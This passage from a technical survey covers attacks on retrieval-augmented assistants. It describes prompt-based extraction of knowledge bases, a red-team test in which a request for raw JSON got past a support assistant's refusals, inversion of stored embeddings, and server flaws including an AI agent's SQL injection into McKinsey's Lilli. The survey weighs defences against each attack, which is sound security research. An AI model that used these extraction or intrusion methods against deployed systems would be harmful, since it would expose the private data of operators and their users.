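In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on a store of 1,165 Wikipedia articles, chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. They sent 230 questions from an older public collection, each with a request to copy out the text before it. The questions had little to do with the articles, but a top-k search returns something for every question. The search used keywords (BM25), so this weakness doesn't depend on embeddings.

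The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the retrieved text. Larger models generally copied more. Llama 2 scored 80, 84 and 90 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scored 99. Training to follow instructions raised the score more, by an average of 66 points across four models, because a model that follows useful instructions also follows a request to copy.

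Qi and colleagues then tested 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers had uploaded files. The simple request failed, but a reworded one that asked for the results of the file search worked on all 25, and on 17 of them at the first attempt. With 100 questions, they recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter book (about 32,000 words) from one GPT and 3.22% of their Wikipedia collection (about 51,000 words) from another. The Wikipedia percentage is lower mostly because that collection is much larger.

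These rates are now history. The tests on GPTs date from March 2024, and all the models are obsolete.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, ran a similar attack on a vector database that held either Enron emails or conversations between patients and doctors. When they put random web text in front of the copying request, 115 of 250 prompts made GPT-3.5 repeat at least 20 tokens from the medical conversations. When they named a disease instead, 183 did. With Llama 2 13B, however, the number fell from 96 to 54 when they named a disease.

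### Whether retrieval protects training data

Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, including personal details. Zeng and colleagues tested whether retrieval reduces this. They used GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model whose public training data includes the Enron emails, and sent it 5,000 prompts, such as "My phone number is", designed to draw out personal details.

| Text added to the prompt | Email addresses from training | Phone numbers from training | Phone numbers from the store |
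|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | – |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | – |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A different email collection | 4 | 17 | 65 |

Retrieval almost eliminated the leak of email addresses from the training data. Adding random characters also reduced it, so part of the effect may come from adding any text. But when the store held other people's emails, the model output 82 phone numbers in total, compared with 27 without retrieval. Retrieval therefore protects the training data but exposes the store, which helps only if the store is less sensitive than the training data. The experiment used one small, old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

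### Ordinary questions that fill the gaps

A request to repeat the context is easy to recognise, so in later methods the attacker asks only questions that a real customer might ask and collects the facts from the answers. Choosing the questions is hard because the attacker can't see which documents the search returned. Following up on the last answer can lead away from the collection's subject or back to the same few documents.

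*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack). A program starts with the collection's general subject, lists varied concepts related to it and has a language model write a natural question about one of them. If the assistant has no answer, the program avoids similar concepts afterwards. If the assistant answers, the program looks for a new concept close to the answer but as far as possible from the question, so that the next search returns different documents. When questions or answers begin to repeat, the program moves to another part of the subject.

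*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAGCRAWLER, a program that keeps a knowledge graph of everything the answers have revealed. Suppose a technical support assistant's answers describe three faults and give a software fix for two of them. The graph shows that the third fault has no fix attached, so the program asks for one next. It also favours subjects that have recently produced new facts and those with few links so far.

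Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on samples of 1,000 documents from four collections, retrieving ten documents per question. Coverage, the share of documents that the search returned at least once, is averaged over four models. The last column is for Llama 3 8B alone.

| Collection | IKEA, coverage after 1,000 questions | RAGCRAWLER, coverage after 1,000 questions | Questions RAGCRAWLER needed for 70% |
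|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 18% | 49% | 4,040 |
| Scientific papers | 50% | 65% | 1,163 |
| Consumer health texts | 52% | 77% | 595 |
| Patient–doctor conversations | 64% | 76% | 568 |

RAGCRAWLER averaged 66.8% and IKEA 46.1%. The older RAGThief, which combines requests to copy text with questions that continue the text already extracted, averaged 9.6%. These results depend heavily on the system attacked. When Yao and colleagues changed only the embedding model, RAGCRAWLER's coverage of the biomedical papers with Llama 3 8B rose from 49% to 77%.

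Coverage overstates what the attacker gets, because a document counts even if the answer used only one sentence of it. Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from the collected answers, which gave an answer to only 38% to 53% of the test questions. The samples were also small. At ten documents per question, 1,000 questions produce 10,000 retrievals, which is ten for every document in a sample of 1,000. In a store of a million, the same questions could reach at most 1% of the documents.

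Wang and colleagues report a different measure, the share of search results that had not appeared before. IKEA scored 0.87 on medical conversations over 256 questions. If each question returned four documents, as in one of their experiments, that would be about 890 different documents, less than 1% of the 112,000 in the dataset. Their substitute assistant for a Pokémon collection, built from 512 questions, got 43% of multiple-choice questions right. The original scored 92% in a separate test, so the copy was useful but far from equivalent. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says such results are hard to compare partly because there are no common test settings.

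These attacks can be cheap. The language model that wrote RAGCRAWLER's questions and read the answers cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection, not counting the assistant's own fees. *SNAPRAG* (2026) describes an attack that needs no outside language model.

### Testing whether one document is in the store

Some attackers use a technique called membership inference only to learn whether a particular document is in the collection. That alone can be sensitive if the collection holds the records of patients with one disease. A publisher could also use the technique to check whether a company has indexed its articles.

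In IA, one of the methods Xu and colleagues list, a tester asks questions whose answers depend on whether a particular document is in the datastore. Suppose the tester has a copy of the document and writes 20 questions about details found nowhere else. The model may still guess some answers or have learned them in training, so the tester needs a baseline, which can come from asking similar questions about documents that are certainly not in the store. If the assistant usually answers four out of 20 baseline questions correctly but gets 17 out of 20 right for the target document, the target is probably in the store.

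The tester then has to choose a cut-off. A low one detects more of the documents that are in the store but raises more false alarms, for instance when another document contains the same facts. As with TRACE, the method for tracing planted answers, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when few of the candidates are in the store. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are in the store, a method that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others classifies about 95% of all candidates correctly. But it flags 18 documents correctly and 49 by mistake.

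### A customer support assistant under test

Extraction can work outside the laboratory. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a client's customer support assistant before its release. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant in various ways to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then required answers in a raw data format instead, which worked on attempt 131.

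The replies now included internal procedures written for support staff, details of the assistant's tools and the output of its safety classifier. A small script could then collect the knowledge base one subject at a time. The assistant never revealed its system prompt, so a team that tested only for that leak would have concluded that the assistant was safe.

The real exercise tested one assistant in a pre-production environment. For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrates the method on a mock health insurer with four invented procedures, and notes that the mock-up doesn't reproduce the real exercise's success rates. He concludes that the system prompt had the assistant check the question but not its answer, and that only filtering the output is a reliable fix.

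### Refusing requests and checking answers for copied text

Instructing a model not to repeat any content from its context does little to prevent extraction. When Qi and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model processes the position of each piece of text reduced the share to 58.0%, and combining the two measures reduced it to 52.3%.

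Wang and colleagues tested stronger defences. Their input filters looked for suspicious intentions and keywords, and added a protective instruction. Their output check blocked any answer whose wording overlapped with the stored text by more than a fixed limit. For the medical conversations, the table gives their measure of new documents per place in the search results.

| Attack | No defence | Input filters | Output check |
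|---|---|---|---|
| RAGThief | 0.29 | 0 | 0.36 |
| DGEA | 0.41 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Pirates of the RAG | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 |
| IKEA | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The input filters stopped every attack that relied on manipulative prompts. The output check sharply reduced two of them, but not RAGThief. Neither defence affected IKEA, because its questions are normal and the answers it receives are paraphrases. An output check can stop raw documents and tool results like those in the Quarkslab exercise, but a limit strict enough to block IKEA's answers would also block many answers to honest customers and interfere with legitimate quotations, such as the exact wording of a leave policy.

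### Limiting questions and retrieving less

Limiting how many questions each account can ask slows every method. At 50 questions a day, RAGCRAWLER would need 12 days to cover 70% of the patient–doctor sample and 81 days for the biomedical one. But an attacker can open more accounts, and a limit low enough to stop extraction may inconvenience the heaviest legitimate users.

The operator can also look for suspicious patterns across many questions. Checking questions one at a time flagged only 1.07% of RAGCRAWLER's. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on whole sequences of questions, and it caught all of the RAGThief and DGEA attacks. It caught only 24% of IKEA attacks when the threshold was set to flag 10% of honest use, and 3% when it was set to flag 1%. There is little other work on this problem, and only 2 of the 56 defence works in the survey by Xu and colleagues deal with aims that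 extend over many queries.

Retrieving fewer chunks exposes less per question. On the biomedical papers, RAGCRAWLER's coverage after 1,000 questions was about 28% with five documents per question and over 60% with 20. But with fewer chunks, the model is more likely to miss the answer.

Zeng and colleagues had another model summarize the parts of each retrieved document that were relevant to the question. This roughly halved the leaks from random prompts. It did much less against targeted prompts, because the summary will keep a phone number if the attacker asks for one, and for the Enron emails it even increased the number of personal details exposed.

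Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones. On the Pokémon collection, replacing 10% reduced IKEA's score from 0.61 to 0.13, but the assistant's accuracy fell from 94% to zero. That drop is surprising for so small a change, and it rules out this version of the defence.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that filters lack. It adds randomness so that no single document has much influence on the answers. In its basic form, adding or removing one document changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^ε. The operator chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

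The same limit applies to correct answers. Suppose only one document says who pays the train fare, and without it the assistant would guess correctly 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so adding the document can raise that rate to at most 2.7%. At ε = 5, the factor is 148, which is large enough to allow a reliable answer but also a verbatim copy. By the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive answers add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.05 have a total ε of 5.

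Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when many documents support the same answer, as with a common side effect in thousands of patient records. It therefore suits questions about general patterns better than questions about one policy or one patient. It protects individual documents but not the collection as a whole, so a rival could still copy information that many of them share.

Every defence leaves some way to draw text out, so an operator should also consider what has to be in the assistant's store. The customers in the Quarkslab exercise did not need procedures written for support staff. If a few facts in such a procedure are useful to customers, the staff can write a public version and keep the original in an index that the customers' assistant never searches.

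## Recovering text from stored embeddings: vec2text and its tests on commercial models

Someone with a copy of the stored embeddings can try to recover the text without using the assistant's answers. The copy might come from a break-in, a badly configured server or a dishonest employee of the hosting company. If it contains only vectors, their owner may assume that nothing has leaked, because people can't read a list of 1,536 numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings keep a text's meaning but discard its wording, so that nobody could reconstruct the text. Embedding inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a text from its embedding.

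Inversion would gain an intruder little in most RAG systems, because the database stores each chunk's text beside its vector and anyone who can read one can usually read the other. It matters when an intruder can read the vectors but not the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted databases to which a customer sends only vectors. The service returns the number of the closest match, and the customer looks up the text on its own computers. Vectors may also appear without readable text in a cache, in traffic between two programs, or in a database whose operator encrypts the text but not the embeddings. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) adds the case of a search tool for public documents, where the sensitive text is the user's question, which may mention an illness.

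### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, the method most later tests build on. An embedding model can't be run in reverse, and there are too many possible sentences to try them all. But an attacker who can use the same embedding model can embed any guess and measure how close it is to the stolen vector, called the target. Vec2text uses two language models of about 235 million parameters each and works as follows.

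1. The first model takes the target vector and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the embedding model.
3. The second model, the corrector, takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two vectors match or a set number of rounds has passed.

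To train the two models, the attacker embeds millions of public texts. The first model learns to reconstruct the texts from their vectors, and the corrector learns to fix the first model's mistakes. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35.

In one example, the hidden text was a Wikipedia sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, and the first guess already included his correct name.

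| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The last correction was a comma. The attacker can tell when to stop without knowing the original text, because two different texts almost never have exactly the same embedding.

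Most of the method's accuracy comes from the comparison in step 3. In one test, the full method recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version whose corrector never received the guess's vector recovered 4.2%. Following several guesses at once also improves recovery. With eight guesses, each round produces up to 64 corrections, and the attacker embeds them all and keeps the eight whose vectors are closest to the target.

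### The 92% result and longer texts

In its best-known result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens (about two dozen words), the length and kind of text on which Morris and colleagues had trained it. The embedding model was GTR-base, which is freely available, and the attack ran for 50 rounds with several guesses at once. With one guess at a time, it recovered 40.6%. The best rate for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which like GTR-base is now an old model, was 60.9% at 32 tokens.

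Morris and colleagues also embedded hospital notes, again cut to 32 tokens, that contained invented patient names. They recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly, so an attacker could learn who was in hospital without recovering the whole text.

Recovery gets much worse as texts get longer. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated many of the 2023 tests. The table gives the BLEU scores from both sets of tests for text-embedding-ada-002. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences of two texts match, on a scale from 0 to 100.

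| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| MS-MARCO web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Natural Questions passages | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| News articles, cut short | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

An embedding has a fixed size, so the vector for a longer text must encode more details in the same number of values. Changing one date in a 100-word passage barely changes its embedding, which gives the corrector little information for fixing a wrong date. Vec2text can still recover many of the words. In the original test on 128-token news articles, it scored 51.5 out of 100 for recovering the right words in any order.

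The attack model also has to suit the length of the text. Seputis and Langerak had only the version trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, which recovered 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 60.9% for the version trained for that length. They used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so their work confirms the measurements but doesn't show that the training can be reproduced.

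Many knowledge bases use chunks of a few hundred words, longer than any text in these tests. Their length probably protects them from being recovered word for word by this method, though not from an attacker who only wants the subject or a name. Users' questions, chat messages and the one-sentence preferences in an agent's memory are at much greater risk because they are short. Seputis and Langerak even recovered 36% of a sample of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, although a password has hardly any meaning for an embedding to capture.

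### The Irvine test of commercial models

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes, of the University of California, Irvine, published a test of vec2text on two newer commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. For each embedding model, they trained a new pair of attack models on 8.8 million web passages, which took 32 to 62 hours on five GPUs.

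They then tried to recover five kinds of text, with 800 samples of each, between 60 and 80 characters long. The general and health-related instructions are requests people might type into a chatbot. For the third kind, a language model reworded the general instructions. The table shows the percentage of samples recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the start or end.

| Text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
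|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Reworded general instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of the health-related instructions exactly from their OpenAI vectors. They had selected these instructions by keyword, and none were clinical notes. Many may share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without much help from the vector. The study has no baseline that guesses the text without the embedding, so its results don't show how much of the recovery depended on the vector.

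Each result also comes from a single training run. With 800 samples, the random choice of texts would shift the 47.4% by about 3.5 points either way, much less than OpenAI's lead over Mistral, but a second training run might shift it further. Elaasar and Lopes therefore warn against treating the table as a privacy ranking of the three models. They also didn't count recovered names or numbers. Their measure of similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 for all the prose, but a sentence with the wrong drug dose could still score well on it.

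GTR-base's 9.0% on Wikipedia passages is far below the 92% reported in 2023, but the new attack was much less thorough. It ran for at most five rounds and followed one guess at a time. It was trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia, and its training passages were up to 128 tokens long, which may have hurt its results on such short samples. An attacker willing to search longer would probably recover more than the table shows.

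### What the attacker needs

To use vec2text, an attacker needs the stolen vectors, the name of the embedding model and access to that model. The attacker can make the millions of training pairs by embedding public text, so they don't have to come from the victim. Anyone with an account can do this for a commercial model. A company that runs a private embedding model is harder to attack.

ALGEN, introduced by Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, needs no access to the victim's embedding model but does need some leaked pairs of text and vector. The attacker first trains a text generator on vectors from an embedding model of their own. They then embed the leaked texts with that model and calculate the matrix W that best converts the victim's vectors into their own, by minimising

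Σ |a − vW|²

where v is the victim's vector for a leaked text, a is the attacker's vector for the same text, and the sum runs over all the pairs. This is ordinary least squares and takes one step. After that, W converts any stolen vector into one that the generator can turn into text.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 out of 100 on Rouge-L, another measure of matching word order, in attacks on two OpenAI models. Vec2text scored below 20 on other embedding models when trained on as few pairs. Chen and colleagues' claim that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack is generous, because one pair gave a score of about 10 and random vectors gave 7. Even with 1,000 pairs, the recovered text was rough, and its names, dates and numbers matched the originals poorly.

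*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that requires only the ability to query the victim's embedding model, without leaked pairs of text and embeddings or a specially trained attack model. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, a general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them using a conversion between the attacker's embedding space and the victim's. Each query to the victim's model improves that conversion.

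All six inversion attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues compare need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. Vec2vec, a 2025 method they did not include, needs neither. It learns to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one by matching the overall shapes of the two collections, without any pairs of vectors known to come from the same text. An attacker could then use tools built for the known model on the translated vectors.

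Raelijohn and colleagues' own attack, published in July 2026, can identify the embedding model but recovers no text. Suppose a search tool covers public documents and shows users which ones it found. The attacker builds a copy of the index with each likely embedding model, sends the same question to the tool and every copy, and compares the results. If the tool returns documents A, B and C while a copy returns A, B and D, that copy uses a different model. With 13 candidate models and three results per question, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions each ruled out every wrong model, and strings of random letters also worked.

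The attack needs a copy of the documents, so it doesn't work as described on a private staff handbook. It also requires the embedding model in use to be among the candidates. The operator can block the attack by hiding the retrieved documents, but users then can't check the assistant's sources. The operator can also drop results below a minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.6, only 194 of the questions still identified the model. The effect on retrieval depends on the embedding model. At that setting, one model found almost as many relevant documents as before, while another dropped from 54% of them to fewer than 2%.

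### Adding noise and rounding the numbers

The simplest defence adds a small random amount to every number in a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and vec2text with GTR-base. They scored search quality from 0 to 1 by how well the top ten results were ranked, averaged over many collections.

| Typical noise per number | Search quality | Recovery (BLEU) |
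|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search loses 2% of its quality and vec2text almost stops working. A GTR-base vector has length 1 and 768 numbers, so this noise reduces its cosine similarity to the original to about 0.96. That is close enough for search to distinguish a leave policy from a canteen menu. But to get a birthday right, vec2text's corrector must distinguish a similarity of 0.99 from 1.00, and the noise obscures that difference. At a noise level of 0.1, the similarity to the original falls to about 0.34, and search fails too.

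The attacker in that test had trained on vectors without noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack that accounts for the noise. It assumes that the attacker can query only the noisy version of the embedding model. The attacker can estimate the amount of noise to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. A neural network then learns to remove noise from vectors without training on any clean ones, and a modified vec2text reconstructs text from the cleaned vectors.

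This raised BLEU on noisy vectors by about 154% over ordinary vec2text. The same gain would raise the 10.3 in the table to about 26, still far below 80.4. Noise therefore reduces the damage but doesn't make the vectors safe to publish. Noise of 0.01 lowered ALGEN's score against an OpenAI model only from 38 to 36.

Rounding is easier than choosing a noise level. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, which also saves memory. Search quality fell by at most 2% on five collections, while BLEU for the recovered text fell from 59 to 19 on one and from 36 to 27 on another. But their attack models were trained on unrounded vectors, and an attacker who trained on rounded vectors might well recover more.

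Differential privacy appears to work against ALGEN in Chen and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that none of the defences they tried does. ALGEN scored between 11 and 13, about the same as with random vectors, and at the weakest privacy setting the vectors were almost as useful as before for sorting sentences into categories. It would be surprising if vectors could keep that much information and still give ALGEN nothing, so the result needs repeating. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the protected vectors still work for search, which requires finer distinctions.

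### Secret transformations and encryption

Another idea is for the owner to multiply every vector by a secret number, which keeps the search results in the same order, but an attacker can undo this without learning the number. Most embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so dividing a multiplied vector by its length restores the original exactly. For example, multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 7 gives (4.2, 5.6), which has length 7, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

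Shuffling the numbers in each vector into a secret order is harder to undo. If the owner uses the same order for documents and questions, every cosine similarity stays the same, so search results don't change. An attack model trained on ordinary vectors should fail on the shuffled ones. But an attacker with leaked pairs of texts and shuffled vectors can learn the order by fitting ALGEN's matrix W, which can represent any reordering. In Chen and colleagues' tests, shuffling lowered ALGEN's score against an OpenAI model only from 38 to 34, and a more general secret matrix lowered it to 32.

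Ordinary disk encryption also leaves search quality unchanged, and it protects a stolen drive or backup. But the database has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so it doesn't stop the hosting company or an intruder on the running server from reading them. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal to compare text embeddings this way. The ranking can stay almost the same, but the search is slower. The server also can't directly use an index such as HNSW, because it can't read the distances.

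### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different approach. For each document, a language model writes ten questions or search phrases that should lead to it. The database stores the embeddings of these "shadow queries" in random order, and none of the document itself. When a user's question comes close to a shadow query, a separate list shows which document that query belongs to. An attacker who inverts a stored vector gets a question about the document instead of its text.

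Feng and colleagues tested this with GTR-base on samples from ten collections. The table shows the word overlap between vec2text's output and the original document, measured by Rouge-1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the collections.

| Defence | Words in common |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Shadow queries | 0.27 |
| Shadow queries, attacker knows the scheme | 0.34 |

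The attacker in the last row looks for vectors that seem to belong to the same document, inverts them all and asks a language model to reconstruct the document. The noise defence was not tested against this kind of attacker, so the comparison makes it look more effective than it is.

Search quality fell by about 4% on average, compared with less than 1% for noise. Search improved on a collection of scientific claims, but on a collection of debates, where the task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. The scheme also stores ten vectors per document instead of one, and a language model has to process every document that is added or changed.

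A shadow query can contain the secret. A good search phrase for a confidential letter about a colleague's illness would probably name both the colleague and the illness, and be short enough for vec2text to recover well. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a document's ten queries together contained between 48% and 80% of its words. These percentages don't show whether the sensitive words were among them. The recovery tests also used only documents cut to 32 tokens and a single embedding model.

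### Embeddings as personal data

Elaasar and Lopes warn that companies that store only embeddings to keep less personal data may be keeping recoverable text without realising it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, information is personal data if it relates to a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. Whether an embedding meets that test should therefore depend on what it was made from and who holds it, not on its numerical form. The embedding of a one-line hospital note is a much stronger candidate than that of a canteen menu, which relates to nobody. Vec2text recovered nine out of ten names from such hospital notes.

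If a database stores a vector under a customer number, anyone holding the database already knows whom the vector concerns without inverting it. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings "technically and perhaps legally" in the same way as the original text. In practice, that means giving vectors the same access limits as their documents.

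## Breaking into the server: ChromaDB and McKinsey's Lilli

Access limits on vectors and documents can fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. Someone who takes over the database server can usually read every chunk as plain text, without reconstructing it from the vectors, and may also be able to change what the model reads next. In 2026, researchers disclosed such flaws in ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and in the web application around Lilli, McKinsey's assistant.

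### A model loaded before the login check

ChromaDB is an open-source vector database with about 13 million downloads a month. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Tonglet (2026), who works for the security company HiddenLayer, describes a flaw in ChromaDB's Python server (CVE-2026-45829). Anyone who could send the server a request could run their own code on it without logging in.

Different embedding models suit different texts, so a program that creates a collection in ChromaDB can choose which model to use. The server then downloads that model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish one. Some models include their own code, and a setting in the request makes the server run it. An attacker could therefore publish a model containing malicious code and send a request that makes the server run that code.

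One of the two separate faults that made this possible was that the server loaded the model a few lines of code before it checked who had sent the request. By the time it rejected the request, the hostile code had already run, though from outside the attempt looked like an ordinary failed call. That code could reach everything the server process could, including the stored documents and the keys to other services. An older version of the same interface, which operators could not turn off, had the same fault.

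The other fault was that the server trusted outside models. It accepted any model name and checked only that each extra setting was a simple value, such as a number or true/false. Correcting the order of the checks would not fix this. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw in requests that change an existing collection. For these requests, the server checks the login first but then loads the model in the same unsafe way, so any user with permission to update a collection can take over the server.

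Many ChromaDB installations don't have the first flaw. It appeared in version 1.0.0 and affects only the Python server. Since that version, ChromaDB's standard start command and Docker images have run a newer server written in Rust. A product can also include ChromaDB as a library without running its server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, an advisory on a related flaw, says the company's AI products include a vulnerable version but do not run the Python server by default.

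HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes another flaw, this one in the Rust server. A logged-in user who has a collection's identifier can read, change or delete its contents even if it belongs to another tenant, because the lookup ignores the tenant. Alice used the same kind of flaw to fetch another company's purchasing policy by its number. Switching to the Rust server is therefore a good remedy for a company that runs ChromaDB for itself, but it exposes a service with several tenants to this flaw.

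### A year without a repaired release

An independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo reported the login flaw to Chroma, the company behind ChromaDB, in November 2025 and got no response, according to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*. HiddenLayer wrote to Chroma's address for security reports on February 17, 2026, and tried other company addresses a week later. On March 5 it contacted an industry group for sharing security information, and on April 16 it tried all of these again, plus social media. It had received no reply when it published the flaw on May 18.

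By late October, nearly a year after the first report, Chroma had still not released a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists every version from 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected, with no solution available. Chroma released 1.5.9 on May 5, and PyPI's *chromadb* page, where developers download the software, still offered it as the current release in late October. Snyk's *chromadb* page, from about the same time, lists five known flaws in that release, two of them critical, and dates the last change to the project's code to three months earlier. Chroma has announced that it is joining the software company Replit, but it isn't clear whether that will speed up a fix.

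HiddenLayer's figure of 73% is the share of publicly reachable ChromaDB servers that ran version 1.0.0 or later. Tonglet found these servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan can't count servers behind a firewall, so the figure doesn't show what share of all ChromaDB servers are exposed. Some of the 73% presumably run the Rust server, which doesn't have the flaw, so the share of exposed servers with the flaw is probably lower than the 73% SecurityWeek reported. Tonglet doesn't give the number of servers found or the share running Python.

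### How an AI agent got into Lilli

Lilli is the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, which has more than 43,000 employees. In early 2025, McKinsey's technology chief told the technology news site The Stack that Lilli searched the firm's documents by embedding and by keyword, then used a reranker and a relevance filter to choose the chunks for each answer. An outsider got in through a weakness outside these steps.

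CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security start-up's AI agent broke into Lilli without a login on February 28, 2026. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in a database.

That endpoint was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run text from a request as a command. Lilli applied the usual protection to the values in each request, keeping them separate from the command, but didn't protect the field names. If a request paired the field name "topic" with the value "steel prices", the software kept "steel prices" separate but pasted "topic" into the command. The agent could therefore replace the field name with a command of its own.

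Error messages repeated the field names, which exposed the flaw. Over 15 attempts, the messages revealed enough of the command's structure for the agent to extract live data. CodeWall says it could read and write the whole production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model fees and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

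### What the agent read, and what it could have changed

CodeWall's announcement gives large totals, but most of them describe what was within reach.

| | CodeWall's account | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Some live data, including employees' search histories | How much the agent retrieved |
| Within reach | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 3.68 million chunks | How CodeWall arrived at the totals |
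| Could have changed | The system prompts | How many prompts, and whether the chunks too |
| Changed | No change reported | – |

CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw. It lists the chunks among its agent's findings beyond the SQL injection, in a database that "anyone could read". It also says a single command could have rewritten the system prompts, which were in the production database. The chunks would have been writable too if they were in that database, but CodeWall does not specifically say that anyone could write to them.

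CodeWall counted 95 configurations, covering both system prompts and model settings. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an analysis from Wharton's AI programme, overstates the number of writable prompts by describing all 95 as writable system prompts.

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability to The Stack and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey didn't dispute that the database was accessible, and its statement didn't mention employees' data or the firm's own research. Both accounts could be true if the agent mostly counted records without opening them. The search histories are harder to reconcile with the statement, because a consultant's searches may well name a client.

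A commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence for its totals, which may be row counts inferred from the database's metadata. The commentary also doubts that two hours and 15 attempts were enough for full access, since this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly, and questions whether McKinsey's policy on reporting security flaws allowed anyone to explore a production database. Price told The Stack that CodeWall regards the policy as explicit authorisation, and that McKinsey's staff corrected the announcement before agreeing on a publication date. Their review makes it unlikely that CodeWall invented the intrusion, but it doesn't confirm every number, and CodeWall has a commercial interest in the story because it sells this kind of testing.

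### Why write access is worse than theft alone

An attacker who can read a knowledge base can steal its secrets, and if they can also write to it, they can change what the assistant tells people from then on.

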